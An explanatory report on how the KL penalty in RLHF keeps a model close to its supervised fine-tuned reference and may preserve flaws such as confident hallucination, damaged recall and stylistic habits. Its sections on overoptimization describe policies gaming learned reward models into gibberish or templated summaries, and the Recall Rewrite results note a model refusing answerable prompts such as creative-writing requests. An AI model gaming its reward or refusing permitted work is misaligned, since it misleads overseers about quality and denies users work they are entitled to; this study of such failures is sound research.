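# How a KL penalty can preserve the flaws of a supervised fine-tuned language model

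## Training by imitation, then by reward with a KL penalty

A KL penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that discourages the model from moving away from a fixed earlier version of itself. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that rewards a model for responses people prefer. The earlier version has usually just been trained to imitate example responses, which can leave it with faults as well as skills. For example, it may make claims it has no basis for, or have habits of style that readers dislike. The penalty applies to any departure from the earlier version, including changes that would correct its faults. An inherited flaw is an unwanted behavior of the imitating model that is still present after reward training.

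### Next-token prediction and demonstrations

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To generate a response, a program samples one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, a language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt is called a policy.

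Pretraining fits these probabilities to a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but continuing a web page is a different task from answering a user. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer users through a sequence of steps that became standard. They hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations, which are example responses for the model to reproduce, and trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 prompts with such responses. This step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it produces the SFT model. The loss for each demonstration is the sum of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token the demonstrator actually wrote. Pretraining uses the same loss on different text. SFT is an instance of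 what robotics calls behavior cloning, which is learning to act by imitating recorded actions.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that this loss does not distinguish important errors, such as making up a fact, from minor ones, such as choosing the less apt of two synonyms. The loss also pushes the model to put probability on every demonstration in the set, including the poor ones.

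### The reward model

People can often judge which of two responses is better more easily than they can write a good one. The next step in the recipe uses such judgments. Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers between four and nine responses to the same prompt, had them rank the responses, and trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number r(x, y). Its training assumes that the probability of a labeler preferring response a to response b is

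1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, a) − r(x, b))))

so that a lead of one point means a preference about 73% of the time. This is the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. Only differences in score enter it, which leaves the zero point free; Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the demonstrations averaged zero.

The resulting scores are informative but far from exact. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on preferences from four fifths of their labelers, the models predicted the remaining labelers' preferences 69.6% of the time. Labelers in the training group agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so part of the error comes from disagreement among people.

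### The penalty as a computer calculates it

Reward training starts from the SFT model and adjusts it to earn high scores. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (for InstructGPT, one called proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes the tokens of well-scored responses more likely. With the penalty included, the objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy || reference)

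The reference policy is a frozen model, often the SFT model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log policy(y | x) − log reference(y | x) over responses sampled from the policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat. Because the average is over the policy's own responses, the penalty is large where the policy puts substantial probability on text that the reference would rarely produce. Statisticians call this direction the reverse KL.

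Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so training code estimates the divergence from samples. Lambert describes the steps in *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF. The policy generates a response, both models compute the log-probability of each token in it, and the code subtracts one model's values from the other's. Suppose the response is "Heavy rain today", each word is one token, and β is 0.1.

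| Token | Policy | Reference | Difference in log-probability | Charge at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.693 | 0.0693 |
| rain | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| today | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.288 | −0.0288 |
| Whole response | 0.12 | 0.08 | +0.405 | 0.0405 |

The policy makes this response 1.5 times as likely as the reference does, and the logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405. If the reward model scores the response at 1.0, the training signal is about 0.96 after the KL penalty is subtracted. The reward model scores the whole response, but the penalty is computed for each token, so the algorithm can identify which word departed from the reference. The penalty for "Today" is slightly negative because the policy assigns it a lower probability than the reference does. Negative terms like this can make the total penalty for a single response negative, but the average over the policy's responses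 cannot fall below zero, and it equals zero only if the two models agree everywhere.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. They also trained models to continue passages from novels in a cheerful tone, adjusting β during training to hold the divergence at 10 nats. That is a large divergence for a continuation of about 24 tokens. It means that, on a geometric average, the policy makes its own continuations about 22,000 times as likely as the reference does.

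### Why developers added it

Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model without the penalty, using a sentiment classifier instead of human judges to supply the reward. The classifier rated the results 99.97% positive. The continuations printed in the paper are identical for every passage and consist of strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Adding a bonus for variety produced more varied gibberish that scored just as well. Evidently more than variety was missing, since nothing in the reward kept the text English. The KL penalty does that by keeping the trained model close to a language model.

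A reward model trained on human comparisons fails more gradually. Its training comparisons contain mostly text from the SFT model or something near it, so its scores for other kinds of text are extrapolations. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarizing policies with weaker and weaker penalties and asked labelers to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse while the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. A strongly optimized policy summarized a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by complaints and a plea for help. Its other summaries followed nearly the same template, though they still conveyed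 the rough gist of the posts.

Overoptimization means raising a learned reward past the point where real quality stops improving. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it by using a large reward model in place of human judges and training smaller reward models on its judgments. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) write that limiting the policy's divergence from a reference has since become the consensus remedy. They add that the right limit depends on how many comparisons the reward model learned from and should grow only with the logarithm of that number, so doubling the comparisons raises the limit by about 0.7 nats.

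The penalty may do no more than stopping training early would. When Gao and colleagues varied β, the true score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and a larger β only made the policy settle sooner. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training algorithm's settings.

Another argument for the penalty applies even if the reward is perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observe in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the policy that maximizes reward alone puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. A language model should normally be able to say a good thing in more than one way, and the penalty preserves some of that variety.

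### Starting point and reference

In the InstructGPT recipe, reward training starts from the SFT model's weights, and the KL penalty uses a frozen copy of that model as its reference. These two roles can be separated. Gao and colleagues started most of their runs from an SFT model but set β to zero, so no penalty pulled the policy back toward it. The reference also need not come directly from imitation. According to Lambert, it is most often the instruction-tuned model but can be an earlier checkpoint from reward training. If a flaw of the SFT model survives, the penalty may be preserving it, or training may have started with the flaw and not moved far enough to remove it.

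A KL penalty toward a reference remains the most common safeguard in RLHF implementations, usually with a small fixed β. Many recipes that train on verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the answer is right, have dropped it. Such rewards are harder to exploit than a reward model's scores. Lambert's *Lecture 10* lists the open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among those trained without the penalty. In his group's experiments with agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the group left it out of the final recipe.

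### What the penalized objective aims at

The penalized objective has an exact solution, which this report's subject turns on. For each prompt, the best possible policy is

optimum(y | x) = reference(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for r and substitute it into the objective. For a given prompt, what remains is β log Z(x) − β · KL(policy || optimum). No choice of policy affects the first term, and the second is zero exactly when the policy equals the optimum. This distribution is the KL-regularized optimum. It takes the reference's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. At a β of 0.1, a response that scores 0.2 higher than another has its weight multiplied by an extra factor of e², or about 7.4. As β grows, the optimum approaches the reference;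 as β shrinks, it concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those the reference can produce at all.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the optimum as the posterior. The SFT model's tendencies then enter reward training as prior beliefs about what a response should look like, and the reward has to outweigh them. This reading also distinguishes a wrong target, caused by a bad reward or prior, from a failure of training to reach a good target. The second problem occurred in the sentiment experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, where the policies' reward was still clearly below the calculated optimum after two million sampled continuations. Longer training closed most of the gap.

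Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula for the optimum around, so that it expresses the reward through the policy: r equals β · log(policy/reference) plus β log Z(x). In a comparison between two responses to the same prompt, the Z term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from pairs of a preferred response w and a rejected response l:

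−log σ( β · log[policy(w)/reference(w)] − β · log[policy(l)/reference(l)] )

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the reward model's training. Minimizing it raises the probability of preferred responses against rejected ones, always measured relative to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model as both reference and starting point whenever it is available, so dropping the reward model does not remove the SFT model's influence.

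### A year of birth

Suppose a user asks an assistant for the birth year of an obscure schoolteacher and poet, and the model doesn't know it. The demonstrations it was trained on answer every question of this form with a year, because the people who wrote them knew the answer or looked it up. The SFT model has learned to do the same, so it states a year, perhaps 1874, as confidently as it would state Darwin's birth year. It would be better to abstain, which means answering "I don't know" or otherwise declining to assert an answer.

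Reward training could in principle correct this habit. A reward model can score an admission of ignorance above a wrong date, and the training algorithm will then favor the admission whenever the policy produces it. But training starts from the SFT model, which almost always names a year, and the KL penalty discourages departures from it, so it is unclear whether reward training will correct the habit.

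## How imitation teaches a model to assert what it does not know

When a demonstrator answers a question about someone's birth year, the demonstration records the year but not how the demonstrator knew it. SFT then trains the model to produce the same year from the question alone, whether or not the model has any way of knowing it.

### Guessing what the demonstrator knew

Let h stand for whatever the demonstrator knew and the model does not. For the schoolteacher and poet, h is her true year of birth. A model that imitates as well as possible without seeing h gives each response x the probability

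P(x) = Σ P(x | h) · P(h)

where the sum runs over every value h could have. P(x | h) is the probability that a demonstrator who knew h would write x, and P(h) is how probable that value is given everything the model does know. Another procedure yields responses with exactly the same probabilities: pick a value of h at random according to P(h), then write what a demonstrator who knew it would have written. Perfect imitation therefore amounts to guessing the missing fact and then acting as if one had observed it.

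Suppose the model can infer only that the poet was born between 1850 and 1889 from her name and the style of her verse, with all 40 years equally likely. A demonstrator who knew the year would have stated it, whatever it was, so the model learns to give each year a probability of 1/40 and "I don't know" a probability of zero. It then states one of the years, perhaps 1874, and is right one time in 40. If demonstrators had failed to find the year for 2% of such questions and said so, the model would learn to abstain about 2% of the time. That rate depends on how well the demonstrators searched and has little to do with what the model knows.

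The loss function reinforces this behavior. If the model assigns a probability of 1/40 to each year, its average loss on the year is log 40, or 3.69 nats. A more cautious model might put half its probability on "I don't know" and divide the rest evenly among the years. Each year would then have a probability of 1/80 and the loss would rise to 4.38 nats, so further SFT would remove the caution.

The model is still uncertain, since it spreads probability across 40 possible years, and someone who asked the question many times would get many different answers. But a user who asks once sees a single year, stated as confidently as the fact about Darwin.

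The rest of the response then builds on the guess. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why with a game of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so in recordings of the expert the opened box always contains the prize. A model that imitates the recordings without this knowledge picks a box at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half, because it treats its own choice as though the expert had made it. In the same way, a model that has just written 1874 continues as though someone who knew the birth year had written it, and may add that the poet was about 40 when the First World War began.

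In Ortega and colleagues' formalism, the remedy is to treat the model's own outputs as interventions, which carry no information about h and so leave P(h) unchanged. Computing this requires knowing what the expert saw before acting, which ordinary demonstrations don't record. Guessing h and acting on the guess, a strategy called Thompson sampling, can be sound for an agent that sees the result and tries again. But a model answering one question about a poet usually gets no such feedback before the user reads the answer.

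Attaching what the demonstrator relied on to each demonstration, such as the reference work that gave the year, reduces the problem, but people rely on a great deal that they would not think to list. An omission produces no warning, because the model fills the gap with a guess. The variable h can also be a skill. A demonstrator who is good at mental arithmetic may write down a product without using the calculator provided, and a model that is worse at arithmetic will learn to skip the calculator too.

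### How Schulman and Goldberg put the argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought this reasoning to a wider audience in a 2023 talk at Berkeley. As The Decoder reported, he pictured a pretrained model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers off the graph. If a demonstration gives the genre of Star Wars as science fiction, and the graph already contains this, the model learns to output what it knows. If another demonstration gives "Solo" as the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the graph lacks that title, training teaches the model to output a title it does not know. Checking the demonstrations for accuracy would not prevent this, because both are true.

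Schulman expected this problem to be worse when developers train a small model on ChatGPT's answers, because the small model has fewer facts to draw on. He also thought language models can estimate whether they know an answer, at least for simple questions. If so, a model could learn how to express doubt from demonstrations and when to express it from reinforcement learning.

Later that spring Yoav Goldberg, a specialist in language processing, restated the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). He limits it to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge, which excludes tasks such as summarizing a supplied text or writing a story. If the model knows the answer in a demonstration, training strengthens the link between question and answer, as the developer wants. If it doesn't, the model may memorize that particular answer, which does little harm and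 little good, or it may learn more generally to make things up. Developers cannot simply avoid demonstrations with answers the model doesn't know, because they can't tell which ones those are.

One of Goldberg's readers objected that when training adjusts all of a model's weights, the model can learn the new fact just as it learns facts in pretraining, and that nobody thinks pretraining on true statements teaches a model to lie. Another thought the hallucination figures published for InstructGPT were evidence against Goldberg's argument. The objection about weights is serious, because the formula for P(x) describes an ideal imitator, and experiments have to show whether a real network memorizes or generalizes.

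### When the model knows more than the demonstrator

The same mismatch can teach a model to withhold what it knows. Suppose the pretraining text included a biography of the poet, but the demonstrator searched, found nothing and wrote "I don't know". SFT then trains the model to abstain on a question it could have answered. When developers train one model on another's output, Goldberg expects the student to learn both to invent facts that only the teacher knew and to withhold facts that only the student knows. A model could also learn to ask the user for information it already has.

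Declining to answer a question the model could answer is usually less harmful than inventing a date, though it would lead an observer to underestimate the model. The same model can make both mistakes, on different subjects. The training data therefore has to pair admissions of ignorance with the questions that this particular model cannot answer, and adding more admissions is not enough.

### Unfamiliar questions get the answers that unfamiliar examples had

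Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this point directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They hypothesized that a model may be unable to learn the individual answers to training questions about things it has never encountered, but can still lower its loss by learning what sort of answer such questions tend to have. The best it can do is give the same distribution of answers to every unfamiliar question, choosing the distribution that minimizes the loss over all the unfamiliar examples together. They call this a "blind guess". They predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on this guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

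One experiment used Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test with answers A to D. A question counted as unfamiliar if the pretrained model, after seeing a few examples, gave the correct letter less than about 70% probability. In one training set, the correct letters were evenly distributed across all questions. In another, they were evenly distributed across the familiar questions, but the answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both resulting models favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved toward 25% for each letter, and the second model's moved toward half B and half C.

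The experiment on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, is closer to the poet's case. Kang and colleagues sampled 12 answers to each question from the pretrained model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then trained three models on the same questions with different labels.

- With the true answer on every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
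- With "I don't know" on the unfamiliar questions only, it increasingly said "I don't know" instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" labels placed at random, it abstained at a rate that had nothing to do with familiarity.

The random labels matter most for the argument. The model trained on them saw just as many examples of abstention and started with the same knowledge, yet it did not learn to abstain based on what it knew. This matches the formula's prediction for an imitator whose demonstrator's admissions of ignorance are unrelated to the imitator's own ignorance. The evidence comes from one fairly small model giving short answers, and Kang and colleagues leave open what happens with partly familiar questions, which are common in practice.

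### Removing claims the model cannot recall

Real demonstrations are longer, and a single one may mix claims the model can recall with claims it can't. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of claim. They took 3,468 prompts and human-written responses from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, and used a method called Recall Rewrite to adapt the responses to what Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, could recall before fine-tuning.

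1. A stronger model splits each response into separate claims and sets aside those that require no knowledge, such as opinions.
2. For each remaining claim it writes five differently worded questions, and the base model answers each question twice.
3. The stronger model compares the answers with the claim. The claim counts as known if at least two of the questions drew an answer that implies it and no more than two drew an answer that contradicts it.
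4. The stronger model rewrites the response without the unknown claims. If too little is left to answer the prompt, it writes a refusal.

About 79% of the claims that required knowledge passed. Becker and colleagues then fine-tuned the base model on the rewritten responses and asked it for biographies of 500 people, checking each claim against the person's Wikipedia page. The table compares the result with ordinary SFT and two earlier methods, one that trains the model on its own output instead of the human responses and one that deletes claims whose wording the base model assigns low probability. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

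| Training responses | Refusals | Supported claims | Share supported | Unsupported claims (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 9,000 |
| Model's own output | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 9,800 |
| Improbable claims deleted | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 6,100 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 2,000 |

With Recall Rewrite, the model refused to write half the biographies and made about half as many supported claims overall, while unsupported claims fell by more than three quarters. Almost all the refusals were for people about whom the ordinary SFT model had made things up. The biographies it did write still averaged about ten supported claims, though these were presumably about better-known people. Deleting improbable claims gave a smaller improvement with no loss of supported claims and no extra refusals, so abstention does not fully explain the gain.

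The rewriting also introduces refusals into the training data, which alone might have made the model more reticent. To test this, Becker and colleagues built three training sets with the same prompts, each containing 302 refusals and 1,777 other responses. They varied only which knowledge-dependent claims stayed in the other responses. When the model could recall all of those claims, it refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies, and 51.8% of the claims it made were supported. When it could recall half, it refused 13, and 39.5% of its claims were supported. When it could recall none, it refused 4, and 39.1% were supported. The responses differed somewhat in length, which Becker and colleagues did not control.

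The same number of refusals in training led to 214 refusals in one model and 4 in another. Examples of declining to answer had almost no effect on biographies when other examples asserted things the model could not have known. Even a half share of such claims produced nearly the full effect, and a test at 10% would be useful.

The more cautious model sometimes refused prompts it should have answered. On prompts built around invented concepts, Recall Rewrite raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused from 43.9% to 66.3%, but a larger fraction of its refusals were for questions that had an answer. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of following instructions, and most of those 30 were requests for creative writing.

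### Wrong answers to questions the model used to get right

The best-known experiment on this subject measured a different kind of error. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on questions built from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who someone is married to. Before fine-tuning, they tested what the model knew by asking each question with ten different sets of worked examples, taking the most likely answer and 16 random samples each time. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never got it right in these 170 attempts. They then built training sets of 6,142 questions each, with the share of unknown facts ranging from none to all.

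More unknown facts meant lower accuracy on new questions, but mainly after long training. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the point of best performance on a validation set, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, most of the unknown facts had not yet sunk in, and deleting them from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had learned them all and the damage was plain. Across all these runs a simple linear formula fits the results well:

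accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

where K and U are the fractions of the training set that consist of known and unknown facts the model has learned to answer. Accuracy on kinds of questions absent from training followed the same pattern. Learning where unfamiliar places are made the model worse at saying who founded a company.

Gekhman and colleagues took that spillover as a sign that the model was learning to answer without grounds. But the model also got worse on the facts it had known best. When the training set consisted entirely of unknown facts, accuracy on those best-known facts fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after full training. An imitator that guesses only where it lacks h should still answer these questions correctly, because it has h. The argument from P(x) explains why the model would invent a birth year for the poet, but not why it would forget Darwin's.

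Gekhman and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model could answer after pretraining, whether it has forgotten the fact or still stores it but can no longer produce it. Questions the model never could answer contribute almost nothing to the differences they report, because every version of the model gets them wrong. Only one of their experiments tests whether the model can learn to abstain. They took a training set in which half the questions were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". With the original answers, the trained model attempted every test question and got 43.0% right. With the replacements, it attempted 58.7% and got 61.8% of those right. Per hundred questions, that is about 36 correct answers instead of 43, and 22 wrong ones instead of 57. The relabeled model's accuracy also held steady through 50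 passes over the training data, while the original's fell to 38.8%.

### New facts that overwrite old ones

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), attributes those errors to new facts interfering with similar facts the model already has, rather than to the model's willingness to answer.

A later experiment repeated the earlier design with the small model Qwen 2.5 1.5B, mixing 8,000 known facts with 8,000 unknown ones and testing on known facts held out of training. Test accuracy peaked at 93% within the first two passes through the training data, then dropped by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. Two larger models lost 11 to 12 points under the same conditions. When training contained only known facts, the small model's accuracy stayed near 96%.

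To test whether interference or a habit of answering made the model less accurate on real places, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names spliced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers like "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the answers for both kinds of place, and it could not have known any of them beforehand. If learning to answer such questions had caused the damage, both kinds should have caused about the same amount. But accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million spliced names and by between 0 and 4 points with identifiers, however many there were. This difference also counts against the idea that the model had run out of capacity, since a million facts take up capacity whatever the places are called.

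Partly random names gave intermediate results. Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two pieces of each spliced name with random characters and trained on 10,000 places of each kind. They measured how closely the original model's internal representations of the new names resembled those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy (points) |
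|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Spliced, two pieces randomized | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Spliced, one piece randomized | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Spliced from real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

They explain the pattern by treating the network as a memory that links a representation of each subject, its key, to an answer. A training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" raises the score of Greece for Bergadena. It also changes the score of Greece for Milan, by an amount proportional to

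k(Bergadena) · k(Milan)

the dot product of the two keys. Similar names have similar keys, so enough of these steps can push Greece above Italy as the answer for Milan. A fact is safer the further its answer leads the alternatives, which fits with another of their results. Facts the model had answered correctly only some of the time before fine-tuning suffered a larger loss, about 21 points. The mathematics rests on several simplifications, and Kaplan and colleagues use it to predict which facts suffer more, without trying to predict how much.

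Their remedy also uses a KL penalty. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts only, so that it learned the format of the task, and froze a copy. Then they trained the model on the full mixture while penalizing divergence from the copy's predictions at each token of the training text, a method they call self-distillation. The penalty is KL(copy || model), the reverse of the order used in RLHF. Accuracy on the held-out facts ended only about 2 points below its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Penalties that kept the weights near their earlier values recovered at most about 5 of the 15 points lost.

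When Kaplan and colleagues froze the copy after more passes through the mixed data, the protection got weaker, because the copy had begun to forget too. A KL term keeps a model close to its reference, whether or not the reference is good. Here the reference was worth staying close to, but in RLHF it is often an SFT model that has finished training and already has its flaws.

The losses were smaller with ordinary instruction data. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions with model-written responses, standard SFT left the model 7.4 points below the peak on known facts and 2.6 points below where it started. Self-distillation left it 3.1 points above where it started.

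### What each explanation covers

Kaplan and colleagues count only wrong answers to questions the model used to get right, while the behavior-cloning argument is about unfounded answers to questions it never could answer. Their result with identifiers does weaken one interpretation of the earlier experiment, in which a general habit of answering without grounds impairs recall of known facts. But interference between similar names doesn't explain whether a model abstains, so it doesn't explain why Kang and colleagues could turn wrong answers into admissions of ignorance by relabeling the unfamiliar examples, or why the same 302 refusals had such different effects in the experiments of Becker and colleagues.

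The identifiers may also be a weaker test of habit than they seem. A string like "Loc_fcfb46ee" is unusual, so a model could learn to guess a country for such strings without changing how it treats ordinary names. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, give some reason to suspect this. They invented 3,000 people with birth years, death years, fields of study and universities, taught a small model about 2,000 of them, and then fine-tuned it on tasks that required facts about the rest. Accuracy on the people it had already learned about dropped by 25.6 points on the same task, by 17 to 19 points on tasks with similar wording, and by only 6 or 7 points on tasks with different wording. Whether the tasks had the same meaning made little difference. If an error spreads through similar wording, it would be slow to spread from identifiers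 to cities, whether its cause is habit or interference.

Dang and colleagues also examined the model's internals and found that, after training on unknown people, it gave less weight to the person's name when producing an answer. Accuracy fell along with that weight. A model that gives the name little weight will produce much the same answer whoever the question is about, which is close to the blind guess that Kang and colleagues described. The damage was worst when the training data contained no known example of a given type of fact. A few hundred birth years that are all unknown to the model could therefore do more harm than a larger number of unknown ones mixed with known ones.

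The two explanations are compatible, and one round of SFT can produce both faults. A habit of asserting leads the model to state a year for the poet, whose birth year it never learned, while damaged recall leads it to give a wrong year for Darwin, whose birth year it once gave correctly. The evidence for the habit from relabeling and rewriting is strong, since changing only the unfamiliar material changed how the models responded to unfamiliar questions. The evidence for damaged recall is strong under prolonged training on isolated facts, but weaker for the amounts and kinds of data in ordinary instruction tuning.

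### What reward training would have to correct

A reader cannot tell from a wrong date which fault produced it, but the faults call for different corrections. In the poet's case, the model needs to learn to respond differently when its probabilities are spread over 40 years. This requires no new facts about the poet, and the lesson can carry over to other obscure people. Reward training can teach it, provided the policy sometimes abstains and the gain in reward outweighs the KL penalty.

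Results from Becker and colleagues suggest that later training can change the habit. They tested public checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B Instruct on the same 500 biographies. The model refused 9 after SFT and 200 after DPO, while the share of supported claims rose from 30.7% to 45.7%. After a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it refused 229 and the share reached 51.8%. The total number of supported claims was slightly higher at the end than after SFT. Each stage used different data as well as a different method, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the change came from reward. On a broader set of entities, many without Wikipedia pages, the share of supported claims stayed between 76% and 79% throughout.

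Repairing damaged recall means restoring the fact or the model's access to it. If the SFT model still sometimes gives 1809 as Darwin's birth year, a reward for correct answers can make that response more common. If the year has been lost altogether, the model will produce it only by luck and would have to learn it again from text. Which case is typical remains uncertain. Kaplan and colleagues allow that some of the errors they count may come from impaired recall of facts that are still stored. Results from Dang and colleagues support that possibility. When they added a small portion of known facts at the end of training, accuracy also recovered for people outside that portion, including on types of fact it did not cover.

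Reward training can also hide this kind of damage. If the reward penalizes wrong dates but not abstention, a model that has lost Darwin's birth year will learn to answer "I don't know." Its error rate falls, but it still lacks a fact it had learned in pretraining.

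## How imitation gives a model habits of style

A demonstration that answers the question about the poet might read, "Great question! She was born in 1874." It contains a fact, a way of phrasing the answer and a degree of confidence, which shows only in the absence of a word such as "probably". Becker and colleagues describe the factual claims and the way of answering as intertwined signals, and add that SFT also teaches a model how much detail to give and how sure to sound. The SFT loss does not separate these lessons.

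### Why form is easier to learn than facts

Suppose that 6,000 of 10,000 demonstrations open with "Great question!", and treat the phrase as a single token for simplicity. If the pretrained model gives this opener a probability of 0.1%, raising it to 60% lowers the total loss by about 34,700 nats, after accounting for the higher loss on the other 4,000 demonstrations. The poet's birth year appears in only one demonstration, so learning it perfectly lowers the total loss by 3.69 nats, the log 40 from the earlier example.

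The opener also fits almost any question, so one adjustment to the weights helps with thousands of examples, while each new fact needs its own adjustment. This is consistent with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that models take many passes through the data to learn unfamiliar facts. Layout, length, hedges and tone recur across examples in the same way as the opener.

An ideal imitator would open with "Great question!" 60% of the time, as the demonstrators did, but the settings used to generate text can exaggerate a habit. Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which favors the more probable tokens. If four other openers share the remaining 40% equally, a temperature of 0.6 raises the share of "Great question!" to about 83%. A program that always picks the most probable token will use that opener every time.

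### Learning the manner without the knowledge

In early 2023 several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, collected from shared conversations, a public question-and-answer dataset and chat servers. They then compared the style of the resulting models with ChatGPT's on the same prompts. The last column compares ChatGPT with a second sample of its own output, which gives a rough ceiling for similarity.

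| Measure | LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The imitation models learned ChatGPT's authoritative tone first. They had fully learned it after 20 million tokens, when their use of lists was still far from matching ChatGPT's. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. One of those answers, about reinforcement learning, follows the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but its content is completely wrong.

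Accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of short factual answers, fell from 17% to 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 20% to 15% for the 13-billion-parameter model. ChatGPT scored 31%. Some of the drop may reflect format, since the scoring requires an exact match and the training data was conversational. Training instead on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the test's style raised the larger model to 27%, though so few examples are very unlikely to have supplied many of the facts tested. Still, the models trained on conversational data came to sound far more authoritative without becoming more accurate.

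The changes from tuning are also concentrated in particular words. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a tuned model write responses by always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they checked how the base model (the pretrained model before any tuning) ranked that token given the same preceding text. Across 1,000 prompts, the base model also ranked the chosen token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens whose rank changed most were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Here", "Thank" and the start of "Remember", along with words of apology and refusal. Words that stated the facts of the answer mostly kept their rank.

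Lin and colleagues compared three pairs of base and tuned models, two of which had a tuned model that had gone through SFT only. The tokens that shifted most were much the same in all three pairs, so reward training was not necessary to produce these shifts. The differences between base and tuned models were largest near the start of a response and shrank as it went on.

This method understates how much an early change matters, because the base model is always given the words the tuned model has already written. Once a response begins with "Here are some", a base model will write a list too, and every item counts as unchanged. Lin and colleagues also showed that a base model needs little prompting to adopt the style. In their evaluation, strong base models given a system prompt and three example answers in an assistant's style matched or surpassed tuned versions. The base models must already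 have been able to write like an assistant, and tuning made that style the default.

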